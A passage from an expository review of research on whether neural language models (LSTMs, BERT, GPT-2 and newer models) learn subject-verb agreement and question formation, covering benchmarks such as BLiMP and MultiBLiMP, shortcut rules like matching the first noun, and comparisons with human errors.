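Children aren't told whether the next verb is singular or plural, so success with such labels is weak evidence of what a learner can pick up from unlabeled language. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs of the same size with three other objectives.

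| Objective | Input | Output | Errors, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | the same, plus the verb in its singular form ("is") | singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgement | The keys to the cabinet are here | grammatical or not | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | The keys to the cabinet | the next word | 6.78% |

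Verb inflection is slightly easier than number prediction because the verb's meaning can help identify its subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", "eat" makes sense with "people" but not with "capital". For grammaticality judgement, Linzen and colleagues made half of the training sentences ungrammatical by switching the verb's number, and did not tell the network where the error was. They trained the language model without labels and tested it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms.

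The language model's 6.78% error rate was worse than those of the noun-only baselines, though the baselines were trained on the task itself. On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model was wrong more than half the time. A network with no information about number would be wrong about half the time, so the attractors must have pushed the model towards the wrong form.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the language model had to choose among 10,000 possible next words with the same 50 units that the others used for a two-way choice. To address this, Linzen and colleagues also tested a large language model released by Google, an LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units and about a billion weights, trained on a billion words. On a sample of 500 sentences with a single attractor, it was wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the small language model. They concluded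 that next-word prediction alone is not enough to learn agreement, and that a network needs a more direct training signal.

### The conclusion revised

Two groups reported in 2018 that next-word prediction is enough to learn agreement after all. Kuncoro and colleagues used the same Wikipedia data and the same training and test split, but searched more widely for good training settings and tried larger networks. This table gives error rates by number of attractors for several language models trained only on next-word prediction.

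| Language model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | 32.6% | about 50% | about 65% | about 70% |
| LSTM, 50 units (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| LSTM, 150 units | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| LSTM, 350 units | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Google's model, tested again | 8.0% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% |

The first two rows describe networks of the same size with the same training data. Better training settings reduced the error rate with one attractor by more than 24 percentage points, and adding units reduced it by far less. Kuncoro and colleagues emphasise the effect of size, and with four attractors the error rate falls from 34.7% to 13.8% as the network grows.

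The last row is more puzzling because it shows the same Google model that scored 28.5% in 2016. Both groups tested it on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With samples of that size, chance would account for a difference of a few percentage points, but the gap is about twenty, so the two groups probably ran or scored the model differently. The earlier figure was the main evidence that a larger model does not do better. Google's model still did worse than the 150-unit LSTM, and Kuncoro and colleagues attributed this to the difference between its training text and Wikipedia.

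Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, independently reached the same conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). Their best English LSTM language model had 650 units and was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. It did far better on the 2016 test sentences than the language models in the 2016 study, and came close to the network trained with number labels. They attributed the difference to careful tuning but left open which settings mattered.

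### Sentences without meaning

Gulordava and colleagues also objected that a network could find the subject from meaning instead of grammar. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", for example, neighborhoods and parks don't bark. To prevent this, they replaced each content word in their test sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. Linzen gives the example "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy", where "bark" is still the right form but meaning gives no clue. The method is named after Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless.

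They took the original sentences from treebanks, collections of text with the grammar of each sentence marked, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. At least three words had to separate the two words that agree. The pair could be a subject and its verb or, for example, a noun and an adjective in Russian, or two verbs joined by "and" that share a subject. They made nine nonsense versions of each original. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over the five LSTMs that predicted ordinary text best.

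| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences | Five-word statistics, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The last column gives results for a model that relies on counts of word sequences up to five words long. On nonsense sentences, it does about as well as always choosing the more common verb form, so word sequences of that length do not explain the LSTMs' success. The LSTMs were more accurate on meaningful sentences, but they kept most of that accuracy on nonsense ones.

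The English figures come from only 41 original sentences of two types. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English is hardest because it has few endings that mark number and many words that can be either nouns or verbs. For example, both "need" and "needs" are possible after "if you have any questions or", since "needs" can be a noun.

For Italian they also asked people, recruited online, to choose between the singular and plural forms for the same sentences. People got 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonsense sentences right, two to three points above the LSTM. The hardest constructions for people were often hard for the LSTM too. One nonsense phrase meant roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", and both the people and the network tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules" instead of "orchard". That is a sensible reading, so some of the errors on nonsense sentences come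 from ambiguity in the sentences themselves.

The four languages showed the same general pattern, and Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that language models can build abstract grammatical representations from text alone. High accuracy could also come from simpler strategies. Kuncoro and colleagues noted that the subject is the first noun in about 80% of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors, so remembering the first noun would often be enough to choose the right verb form.

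### A network that builds phrases

Since the LSTM's errors still increased with each attractor, Kuncoro and colleagues tested whether a network with phrases built into its design would do better. They used a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which generates a sentence together with its syntax tree. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word or closes a phrase. When it closes a phrase, it merges the vectors of the parts into one. In "The flowers in the vase are blooming", the network merges the whole subject into a single vector before it predicts the verb. At that point it keeps only the open sentence, the finished subject and the open verb phrase. If the merged vector resembles the one for "flowers", "vase" can have little effect on the verb's form.

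The RNNG needs trees to train on, which a parser supplied. Averaged over ten training runs, the RNNG made errors on 8.9% of sentences with four attractors, against 14.1% for the best plain LSTM. With two attractors the gap was small (5.5% against 5.8%), and with none or one the RNNG was slightly worse. Kuncoro and colleagues also trained a plain LSTM on the same trees, written out as strings of words and brackets, and it did about as well as an LSTM trained on words alone. The LSTM trained on trees had the same information about phrases as the RNNG, so the RNNG's improvement must have come from its merging step.

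The parser had access to the whole sentence, including the verb, when it built the trees for the test sentences, so the trees might have revealed the correct verb form. Kuncoro and colleagues checked this by using trees built only from the words up to the verb. On samples of 500 sentences, the RNNG did better than before, with 7.1% errors for four attractors instead of 9.4%.

The RNNG was nevertheless the poorer language model by the usual measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The plain LSTM had a perplexity of 72.6 and the RNNG 77.9. Gulordava and colleagues had found that lower perplexity went with better agreement among the 68 LSTMs they trained for each language. These findings are compatible because changes that improve prediction tend to improve agreement among networks of one design, while a different design can do better on rare sentences without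 gaining much on the common ones that dominate perplexity.

### Sentences made from templates

Difficult sentences are rare in ordinary text, and parsers often get them wrong, so collecting them from a corpus yields few examples and some mistakes. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) instead wrote templates for a program to fill in. A template for simple agreement combines "the" with one of several nouns and one of several verbs. The templates produced about 350,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that are as alike as possible except that only one is grammatical, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". For sentences with two nouns, they included all four combinations of singular and plural.

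Earlier tests compared the probabilities of two verb forms, given the words before them. Marvin and Linzen instead compared the probabilities of two complete sentences, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. This makes it possible to test rules where the error does not lie in a single word. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but the second only becomes ungrammatical at "ever".

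They trained one LSTM on the same text and with the same settings as Gulordava and colleagues, and a second that also learned to label each word with a detailed grammatical category. Online participants chose the better sentence of each pair. These are the percentages correct, where guessing would give 50%.

| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
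| next to its subject | The author **laughs** | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| after a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| after a relative clause without its own subject | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| after a relative clause with its own subject | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| inside that relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84 | 89 | 78 |

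The LSTM did about as well as people on the simplest sentences but hardly better than guessing when a phrase or clause separated the subject from its verb. In the fourth row, it was right for 83% of pairs when both nouns were singular, but for only 18% when the subject was plural and the other noun singular ("The authors that the minister likes laugh"). It often preferred a singular verb even when both nouns were plural.

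The LSTM's accuracy also depended on the verb, even though AGREE-SUBJECT applies to all verbs alike. In the simplest sentences it was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims", so part of what it had learned was tied to particular words.

These results look much worse than those of Gulordava and colleagues, and Marvin and Linzen thought this was because their own sentences were harder than those in a small treebank. They did not treat human performance as an upper limit, because people make attraction errors too. The LSTM did better than people on verbs inside the relative clause. Marvin and Linzen suggested that people confuse a verb's subject with the subject of the main clause, whereas the network's errors depend more on nearby nouns.

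### BERT

All of these networks were recurrent. In 2018, Ke Tran and colleagues found that a transformer made three times as many errors as an LSTM on difficult agreement sentences, although its perplexity was slightly better. Yoav Goldberg, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, expected the same weakness in BERT, a transformer that Google had just released. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) reports that BERT instead did well on agreement.

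BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. Goldberg hid the verb in each test sentence and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT was right 96% to 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On Gulordava and colleagues' English nonsense sentences, the smaller of the two released versions scored 83%, against 74% for their LSTM. On Marvin and Linzen's pairs, it scored 85% after a prepositional phrase and 89% after a relative clause with its own subject, where their LSTM had scored 57% and 50%. People had scored 85% on both.

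Goldberg warns that these numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. BERT had access to the words after the verb, which can show whether the verb should be singular or plural, as "documents" does in "The keys to the cabinet are important documents". For this reason he dropped sentences with "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia and nonsense tests. He also dropped verbs missing from BERT's vocabulary. BERT had trained on Wikipedia as well as books, so it may already have processed some of the test sentences, but that can't explain its scores on nonsense and template sentences. The larger version of BERT was often no better than the smaller one.

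*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages and to other kinds of agreement. It found that BERT's accuracy fell slightly as the agreeing words got farther apart and as more distracting nouns came between them. It also noted that hiding a word does not always hide its number, since in French the article before a hidden noun can still show whether it is plural.

### Suites of minimal pairs

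Marvin and Linzen had already included two rules besides agreement. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended the method to much of English grammar. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Six sets concern subject-verb agreement. A sentence's probability depends on its length and how common its words are, as well as on its grammar, so the two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary word. Twenty people judged a sample from every set, and Warstadt and colleagues kept only the sets where the majority usually agreed with the intended answer.

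On BLiMP's agreement sets, a model using five-word statistics got 60.3% right, Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM got 80.1%, and GPT-2, a transformer language model from OpenAI, got 89.0%. Individual people got 90.9%. The LSTM's score is higher than the 50% to 57% that a nearly identical network got on Marvin and Linzen's harder sentences, but BLiMP's figure also includes easier pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" against "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". GPT-2 was further behind people on other rules. On restrictions on where question words can come from, for example, it scored 70.6% and people 84.9%.

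The format spread for practical reasons. Nobody has to label the sentences by hand, because the original writer or the template supplies the right answer. Each item is right or wrong, guessing gives 50%, and a researcher can score any language model by comparing probabilities. Earlier collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences required training an extra classifier on top of the model, which made it unclear whether the classifier or the model had the knowledge. Researchers can also make agreement harder in small steps by adding an attractor or a clause. And psycholinguists had studied people's agreement errors for decades, so researchers had human results to compare with and established methods for collecting more. *Schrödinger's Tree*, a 2021 review of the field, described this kind of testing as "arguably the most popular framework" for assessing whether networks make hierarchical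 generalisations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models on many tasks, includes BLiMP, as does the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on limited amounts of text. But *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings.

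Other groups extended the tests to other languages. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) introduced CLAMS, which adapts Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. It was designed partly to test whether hierarchical rules are easier to learn in languages with more endings, as Gulordava and colleagues' results had suggested. Instead of using templates, the Russian suite *RuBLiMP* (2024) alters sentences from existing text, and a Japanese suite collects examples from linguists' publications.

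### Agreement scores of recent models

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) returned to testing agreement alone, with 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. A program finds a subject and its verb in a treebank, then looks up another form of the verb to make the ungrammatical sentence. It first has to check that the altered sentence is ungrammatical. In the Dutch treebanks, plural subjects before the verb take a plural verb 98.9% of the time, but in the Turkish ones only 16.1%, because Turkish speakers may leave the plural off the verb. The program drops such cases because a model that prefers the singular verb there may be using correct Turkish.

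Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models with downloadable weights, which made few errors on English agreement. OLMo 2, with 32 billion weights, scored 99.5%, Llama 3 scored 99.0% with 70 billion weights and 99.4% with 8 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 98.6%. At this level the test no longer separates large models from much smaller ones. Averaged over all languages, the best two models scored 90.2%, and no model scored above 81.1% on the group of languages with the least text on the web. In 14 languages, small models trained on a single language did significantly better than all the large ones. Further training to act as chat assistants lowered models' scores by about three percentage points on average.

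The English scores are again averages, although the program chose its pairs to balance sentences with and without attractors as far as the treebanks allowed. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple", since even models with 125 million weights average 95.8% on European languages. Jumelet and colleagues also examined what affected the two best models' confidence, measured by the gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences. Attractors reduced their confidence, as they had for the 50-unit LSTM in 2016, but the distance between subject and verb did not.

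## Whether a high agreement score shows knowledge of structure, 2018 to 2026

A high score on sentences with attractors rules out AGREE-RECENT but does not establish AGREE-SUBJECT. The model might follow a different rule about word order, or it might know the right forms of common verbs without having a rule that covers every verb. Researchers have tested both possibilities. They have also compared models' errors with people's, since a learner that handles agreement as people do should make mistakes on the same sentences.

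### Matching the first noun

The simplest alternative to a structural rule is AGREE-FIRST, which matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet", the first noun, "keys", is plural, so AGREE-FIRST correctly gives "are". Adding attractors doesn't change this, because they always come after the head noun. AGREE-FIRST fails only when another noun comes before the subject.

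| Opening of the sentence | Correct verb | AGREE-RECENT | AGREE-FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is | are |
| In the drawer the keys … | are | are | is |
| In the drawer the keys to the cabinet … | are | is | is |

Only the last sentence exposes both rules. It also exposes a learner that goes with the majority, since "drawer" and "cabinet" outnumber "keys".

The subject usually comes first in ordinary text, so AGREE-FIRST, a rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun, gets at least 80% of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors right. With four attractors, the best LSTM language model that Kuncoro and colleagues trained was only slightly better, at 86%. In a 2018 talk, they described a control condition that breaks the link between the first noun and the subject, and concluded that the first noun had confounded the LSTM's results. Linzen and Baroni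 summarise this work as showing that LSTMs give too much weight to the first noun even when it is not the subject's head. Kuncoro and colleagues thought the confound much less likely to affect experiments with people, so sentences that psychologists designed for people may lack a control that networks need.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, measured how often four such rules give the correct form in a French agreement pattern. A French past participle after "avoir" (have) agrees with its object if the object comes first. In "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the number of offers that the director has accepted), "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is. The rules match the participle to the first noun, the last noun, the last word that shows number, or the number that most of the preceding words show. All four wrongly give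 the singular in this example.

On 68,497 sentences from French books, the last-noun rule was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for the other three rules. An LSTM language model scored 80.8%, worse than the last-noun rule, and a transformer trained on the same text scored 93.5%. Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer. They also shuffled the words before the participle, which destroys the syntax. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

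| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5 | 89.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7 | 84.2 | 37.4 |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9 | 74.1 | 32.6 |

In the first row, the transformer scores nearly as well when the words are in random order, so a high score on those sentences is weak evidence that it knows syntax. In the last row, the LSTM does worse than guessing, which means that it relied on misleading surface cues. The transformer gets 74.1% of the sentences in that row right, while each of the four rules gets none. It must have learned something that the rules leave out, but its accuracy still depends on whether the rules agree with the grammar.

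The artificial data for tense reinflection, McCoy and colleagues' task of changing past-tense sentences to the present, have the same weakness. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, point out that the first noun in these sentences, such as "zebra" in "my zebra by the yaks swam", is always the subject of the main verb. AGREE-FIRST would therefore score 100%. This casts doubt only on high scores, since the networks that scored 0% can't have used AGREE-FIRST.

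Ahuja and colleagues raised the problem because transformers with a sequence-to-sequence objective did unexpectedly well on tense reinflection, though they often failed other tests of hierarchical generalisation. They suspected that these networks had learned the shortcut, and measurements inside the networks supported this. For a simpler agreement task, they also introduced a stricter score that counts a sentence as correct only if every verb has the right form. In "my zebras who the yak sees swim", AGREE-FIRST gets "swim" right but produces "see" instead of "sees". AGREE-FIRST scores only 33% by this measure, and the transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained as language models did substantially better.

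Marvin and Linzen's English templates allow a similar check, because they test the verb inside a relative clause as well as the verb after it. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", AGREE-FIRST gets "swims" right and "love" wrong, and AGREE-RECENT does the reverse. Across all combinations of singular and plural nouns, each rule gets one of the two verbs right every time and the other only half the time. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest GPT-2 was right on 98% of the verbs inside such clauses and 99% of the verbs after them, which neither rule can match on both verbs.

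A more complicated word-order rule could match the first verb to the nearest noun and the second verb to the first noun. But it would fail on "The pilots said the officer smiles", where the second verb goes with the nearest noun. GPT-2 got 89% of sentences like this right. No finite test can exclude every rule about word order, but with each new construction, the rules that still fit the results become longer and more contrived.

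### Testing more verbs

The templates contain only a few verbs, and for some constructions only "like", "hate" and "love". Newman and colleagues argued that such tests leave open whether a model can inflect any verb correctly and, separately, whether it correctly inflects the verbs it would actually produce.

A model's agreement score depends on which verbs a researcher tests. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model prefers "are" to "is" but also prefers "exists" to "exist". It scores 100% if the researcher tests only "be" and 50% if the researcher tests both verbs. If the model puts 70% of its probability on "are" and "exist" together and 30% on "is" and "exists", about 70% of the verbs sampled from it will be correct.

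Newman and colleagues turned the second and third calculations into scores. The equally weighted score is the percentage of verbs for which the model prefers the right form, with each verb counting the same. The model-weighted score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell} \left[ P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c) \right]}$$

where $c$ is the rest of the sentence (for GPT-2, only the words before the verb), $\ell$ runs over the verbs, and $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the right and wrong forms. They collected 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single items in a model's vocabulary, which left about 1,000 to 1,250 per model. These are percentages correct for the verbs in the original templates and for the full list, with each verb counting equally.

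| Position of the verb | BERT, template verbs | BERT, all verbs | GPT-2, template verbs | GPT-2, all verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next to its subject | 100 | 94 | 100 | 86 |
| after "The pilots said the officer" | 89 | 67 | 89 | 65 |
| after a prepositional phrase | 93 | 83 | 96 | 76 |
| after a relative clause with its own subject | 91 | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| inside that relative clause | 97 | 95 | 98 | 88 |
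| BLiMP's agreement sentences | 90 | 73 | 91 | 75 |

Results on the template verbs thus overstate how generally the models apply the rule. Errors are more common on verbs to which a model assigns low probability. For relative clauses, BERT was right on fewer than 80% of the verbs in the least probable 0.001% of its predictions, but on more than 94% in the most probable 90%.

The template verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater … are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes" and so lost a third of the possible score. But its most likely verb was "meets", at 20% against 5% for "meet", and it also inflected "encounter", "see" and "face" correctly. The model-weighted score counts these verbs. BERT's was 91% to 93% in nearly all the constructions where other words separate the subject from the verb.

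Some of the GPT-2 answers marked wrong are grammatical, because "The officer experience" could continue as "The officer experience is overwhelming", where "experience" is a noun. This ambiguity affects only sentences in which the subject directly precedes the verb, so it doesn't explain the fall from 96% to 76% after a prepositional phrase.

### How often the model has met a verb

Verbs that are unlikely in a sentence are often rare in the training text too. To test whether rarity itself causes errors, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text alone. This let them count how often each word appeared in the training text and change how often a given verb appeared.

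First, they tested whether BERT has no agreement rule at all and just stores which subjects and verbs go together, which would be more damaging than AGREE-FIRST. They used sentences from the Wikipedia test and nonsense sentences of their own, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". They generated about 7.5 million nonsense sentences from 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, and half had singular subjects.

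| Error rate | Natural, pair in training text | Natural, pair new | Nonsense, pair in training text | Nonsense, pair new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Memorised pairs only | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |

BERT was only slightly less accurate at agreement when the subject and verb had never appeared together in its training text. A model that had only memorised pairs would score at chance on these. This is strong evidence that BERT groups words into something like singular and plural and applies agreement to the groups.

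But BERT's accuracy depended heavily on how often each form of the verb appeared in the training text. In nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and 62.5% of the time when the other form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for example, is 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

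To separate the effect of a verb form's own frequency from the effect of the competing form's frequency, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from BERT's training data, and then put back a controlled number of those sentences. In one series, each form appeared between one and 10,000 times, with singular and plural equally common. The error rate fell steadily as the number of examples rose, and BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. One example could in principle be enough, since a person who hears "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is plural.

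In a second series of experiments, Wei and colleagues held the correct verb form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences in the training data and varied the incorrect form from 1 to 10,000. The more common the incorrect form was, the more often BERT chose it. They interpret BERT's errors on rare verbs in the first series as a sign that it has learned the agreement rule but not which form of those verbs is singular and which is plural. Tests of BERT's internal vectors supported this interpretation but did not explain the second series. Wei and colleagues left open whether BERT lacks the rule for the verbs in that series or has the rule but is overridden by the higher frequency of the incorrect form.

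The French results are similar. About 65% of the participles in Li and colleagues' test are singular, and their transformer got 98.9% of the singular ones right and 83.5% of the plural ones. When they switched the number of every object and participle, so that most answers became plural, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 81.3%. When they instead replaced words to make the sentences nonsense, it fell only to 92.6%. Making the rarer form the correct answer more often thus hurt the model far more than removing the meaning.

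### Comparing errors with people's

People make attraction errors too, so the pattern of a model's errors is more informative than the fact that it makes them. Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard compared the patterns of networks and people in 2018. Like people, their recurrent networks made attraction errors, and at different rates for singular and plural subjects. But a relative clause between subject and verb raised the networks' error rate and lowered people's, and additional attractors made the networks progressively worse but not people. Linzen and Baroni, citing this work, explain that the networks struggle partly because English has no word that marks the end of a relative clause and the networks tend to treat such clauses as short.

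No existing theory predicts all the human results. Arehalli and Linzen (2024) note that agreement attraction in people depends on many properties of a sentence, and they tested whether language models, which can process any sentence, could account for all the effects. Their earlier conference paper, *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, found that the models reproduced only some of them.

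The strongest claim that models differ from people concerned nested clauses. In "The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall", the inner subject "parents" goes with "like" and the outer subject "kid" goes with "is". Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that an LSTM had more trouble with "like" than with "is", even though "is" is farther from its subject. The few units that tracked number were already storing the number of "kid", so the singular noun "neighbour" caused errors on "like".

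In 2021 Lakretz and colleagues asked people to detect agreement errors in the same kind of sentence in Italian. The pattern was very similar to the network's, and the inner verb was the hardest for both. But people remained above chance on that verb, while the network fell below. The group later reported that large transformers also fell below chance on such sentences, which suggested that they lack a human ability to process nested structure.

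Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind replied that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions and practice before the test, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a short prompt with a few example sentences before each test item, still much less than the people had been given, large models did better than the people. The models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that the people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at first.

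This reply removes the main evidence that large language models can't handle nested agreement. A model's score without a prompt depends on both what it has learned about grammar and what it has inferred about the task. The same is true of people, so experimenters normally give them instructions that make the task clear. The reply doesn't change the conclusion about the LSTM, whose errors on the inner verb are known to come from the way it stores number.

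### What an average score hides

Even a fair comparison can miss a difference if it uses one average. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed agreement through training in the PolyPythia models, transformers with 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size has ten versions trained with different random seeds, with copies saved at many points during training. The test sentences resembled "The athletes near the bike know", with every combination of singular and plural nouns, and included versions without a phrase like "near the bike".

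Average accuracy changed little for the first 256 to 512 training steps and then rose gradually. Accuracy on the separate combinations changed much earlier and more abruptly. At first, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. For other verbs, they preferred the more common plural form, such as "know". They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so accuracy rose sharply on "The keys to the cabinets" and collapsed on "The key to the cabinets". All combinations improved together only after that.

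Working out the scores for the cabinet sentences shows how an average can miss such a change.

| Opening of the sentence | Always "is" | AGREE-RECENT | AGREE-SUBJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | right | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets … | right | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinet … | wrong | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinets … | wrong | right | right |
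| Average | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model can switch from always preferring one word to following AGREE-RECENT without changing its average on these four sentences. An average between 50% and 100% is equally hard to interpret, because the model could be slightly unreliable on every combination or fail completely on one.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common each word is, then which words follow which, and then longer patterns. Their study, which they describe as exploratory, covers only English and only attractors inside prepositional phrases. It doesn't establish whether the later improvement comes from a general rule or from increasingly long word patterns.

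### Building a stricter test

These results suggest how to make a pass more informative. If a test uses the frame "In the drawer the key to the cabinet …" and each noun can be singular or plural, there are eight combinations. AGREE-FIRST, AGREE-RECENT and a constant preference for one verb form each get four of the eight right. Matching the majority of the nouns gets six right, because it fails only when both other nouns differ from the subject. All three noun rules fail on those two combinations, "In the drawers the key to the cabinets" and "In the drawer the keys to the cabinet", and a constant preference gets only one of them right. If a model gets both right for hundreds of verbs, including rare ones, none of these shortcuts can account for its score.

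Linzen recommends that researchers also test a model that cannot represent syntax on the same sentences. On Gulordava and colleagues' original Russian sentences, a model with access to only the last four words scored 91.5%, which makes the LSTM's 96.1% less impressive than it looks next to the 50% expected from guessing. Nonsense sentences control for meaning, and comparing the model with people requires equivalent instructions for both.

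A model that passed such a test would have learned to make the verb agree with the subject's head noun across a wide range of sentences and verbs. The result would not show whether the model preferred the hierarchical rule from the start, because natural text includes sentences that contradict the alternative, AGREE-RECENT. About 7,500 of the 142,000 Wikipedia sentences on which Kuncoro and colleagues trained their LSTMs, or about 5%, contained attractors and so contradicted that rule. Measuring a network's own preference requires withholding such sentences from training, which is much easier with artificial data.

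## Question formation with ambiguous training data, 2018 to 2025

In 2007 Frank and Mathis had withheld from training the questions that distinguish the two rules. Their result was hard to interpret because the network's behaviour depended heavily on which auxiliaries a sentence contained, which neither rule predicts. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger recurrent networks and found one design that seemed to favour MOVE-MAIN. A larger study by McCoy and colleagues in 2020 cast doubt on that finding. Most later experiments use the 2020 data or a variation on them.

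### The training data

A program generates all the sentences from a small grammar with a 68-word vocabulary. The sentences describe walruses, yaks and newts that giggle, read or amuse each other, and a noun can be followed by a phrase such as "by the yaks" or by a relative clause. Each input ends with one of the two markers that Frank and Mathis had used, DECL for copying the statement or QUEST for turning it into a question.

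| Type of statement | With DECL | With QUEST |
|---|---|---|
| no relative clause | training | training |
| relative clause on the object | training | training |
| relative clause on the subject | training | withheld |

The training set has 100,000 examples. The test set has 10,000 new examples of the five combinations that occur in training, and the generalisation set has 10,000 examples of the withheld combination. The position of the main auxiliary varies between sentences, so a network cannot find it by counting words.

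These data are ambiguous only about how questions are formed. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", which a network may have to copy, "does" agrees with "walrus", not the nearer "yaks". A learner could take this as a hint that the language's rules depend on phrases. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the hint helps by making two versions of their language. One used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change with the subject, and the other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with it. They trained 100 networks of each of six recurrent designs on each version, 1,200 in all. Every design put the main auxiliary first more often when trained on the version with agreement.

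### Scoring the first word

On the familiar sentence types, most of these networks got nearly every output exactly right. On the withheld type, the best design in 2018 produced only about 13% of the questions correctly, and in 2020 nearly all designs were close to 0%. The networks cut sentences short, repeated words, or wrote the wrong word, such as "yak" for "newt". Few outputs exactly matched what MOVE-FIRST predicts either, so full-sentence accuracy could not show which rule a network leaned towards.

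McCoy and colleagues therefore used first-word accuracy, as Frank and Mathis had. In the 2020 study, most designs began more than 98% of their outputs with one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence, so a score of 5% means that the network fronted the first auxiliary about 95% of the time.

A high score is harder to interpret. Forming a question takes two steps, putting an auxiliary at the front and removing one from inside the sentence, and the first word of the output reflects only the first step. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues sorted the outputs of their most successful design, a GRU with attention, by both steps. They could analyse 65% of all outputs this way.

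| Auxiliary removed | Main auxiliary in front | First auxiliary in front | Some other auxiliary in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| main auxiliary | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| first auxiliary | 24 | 7 | 4 |
| none | 21 | 4 | 2 |

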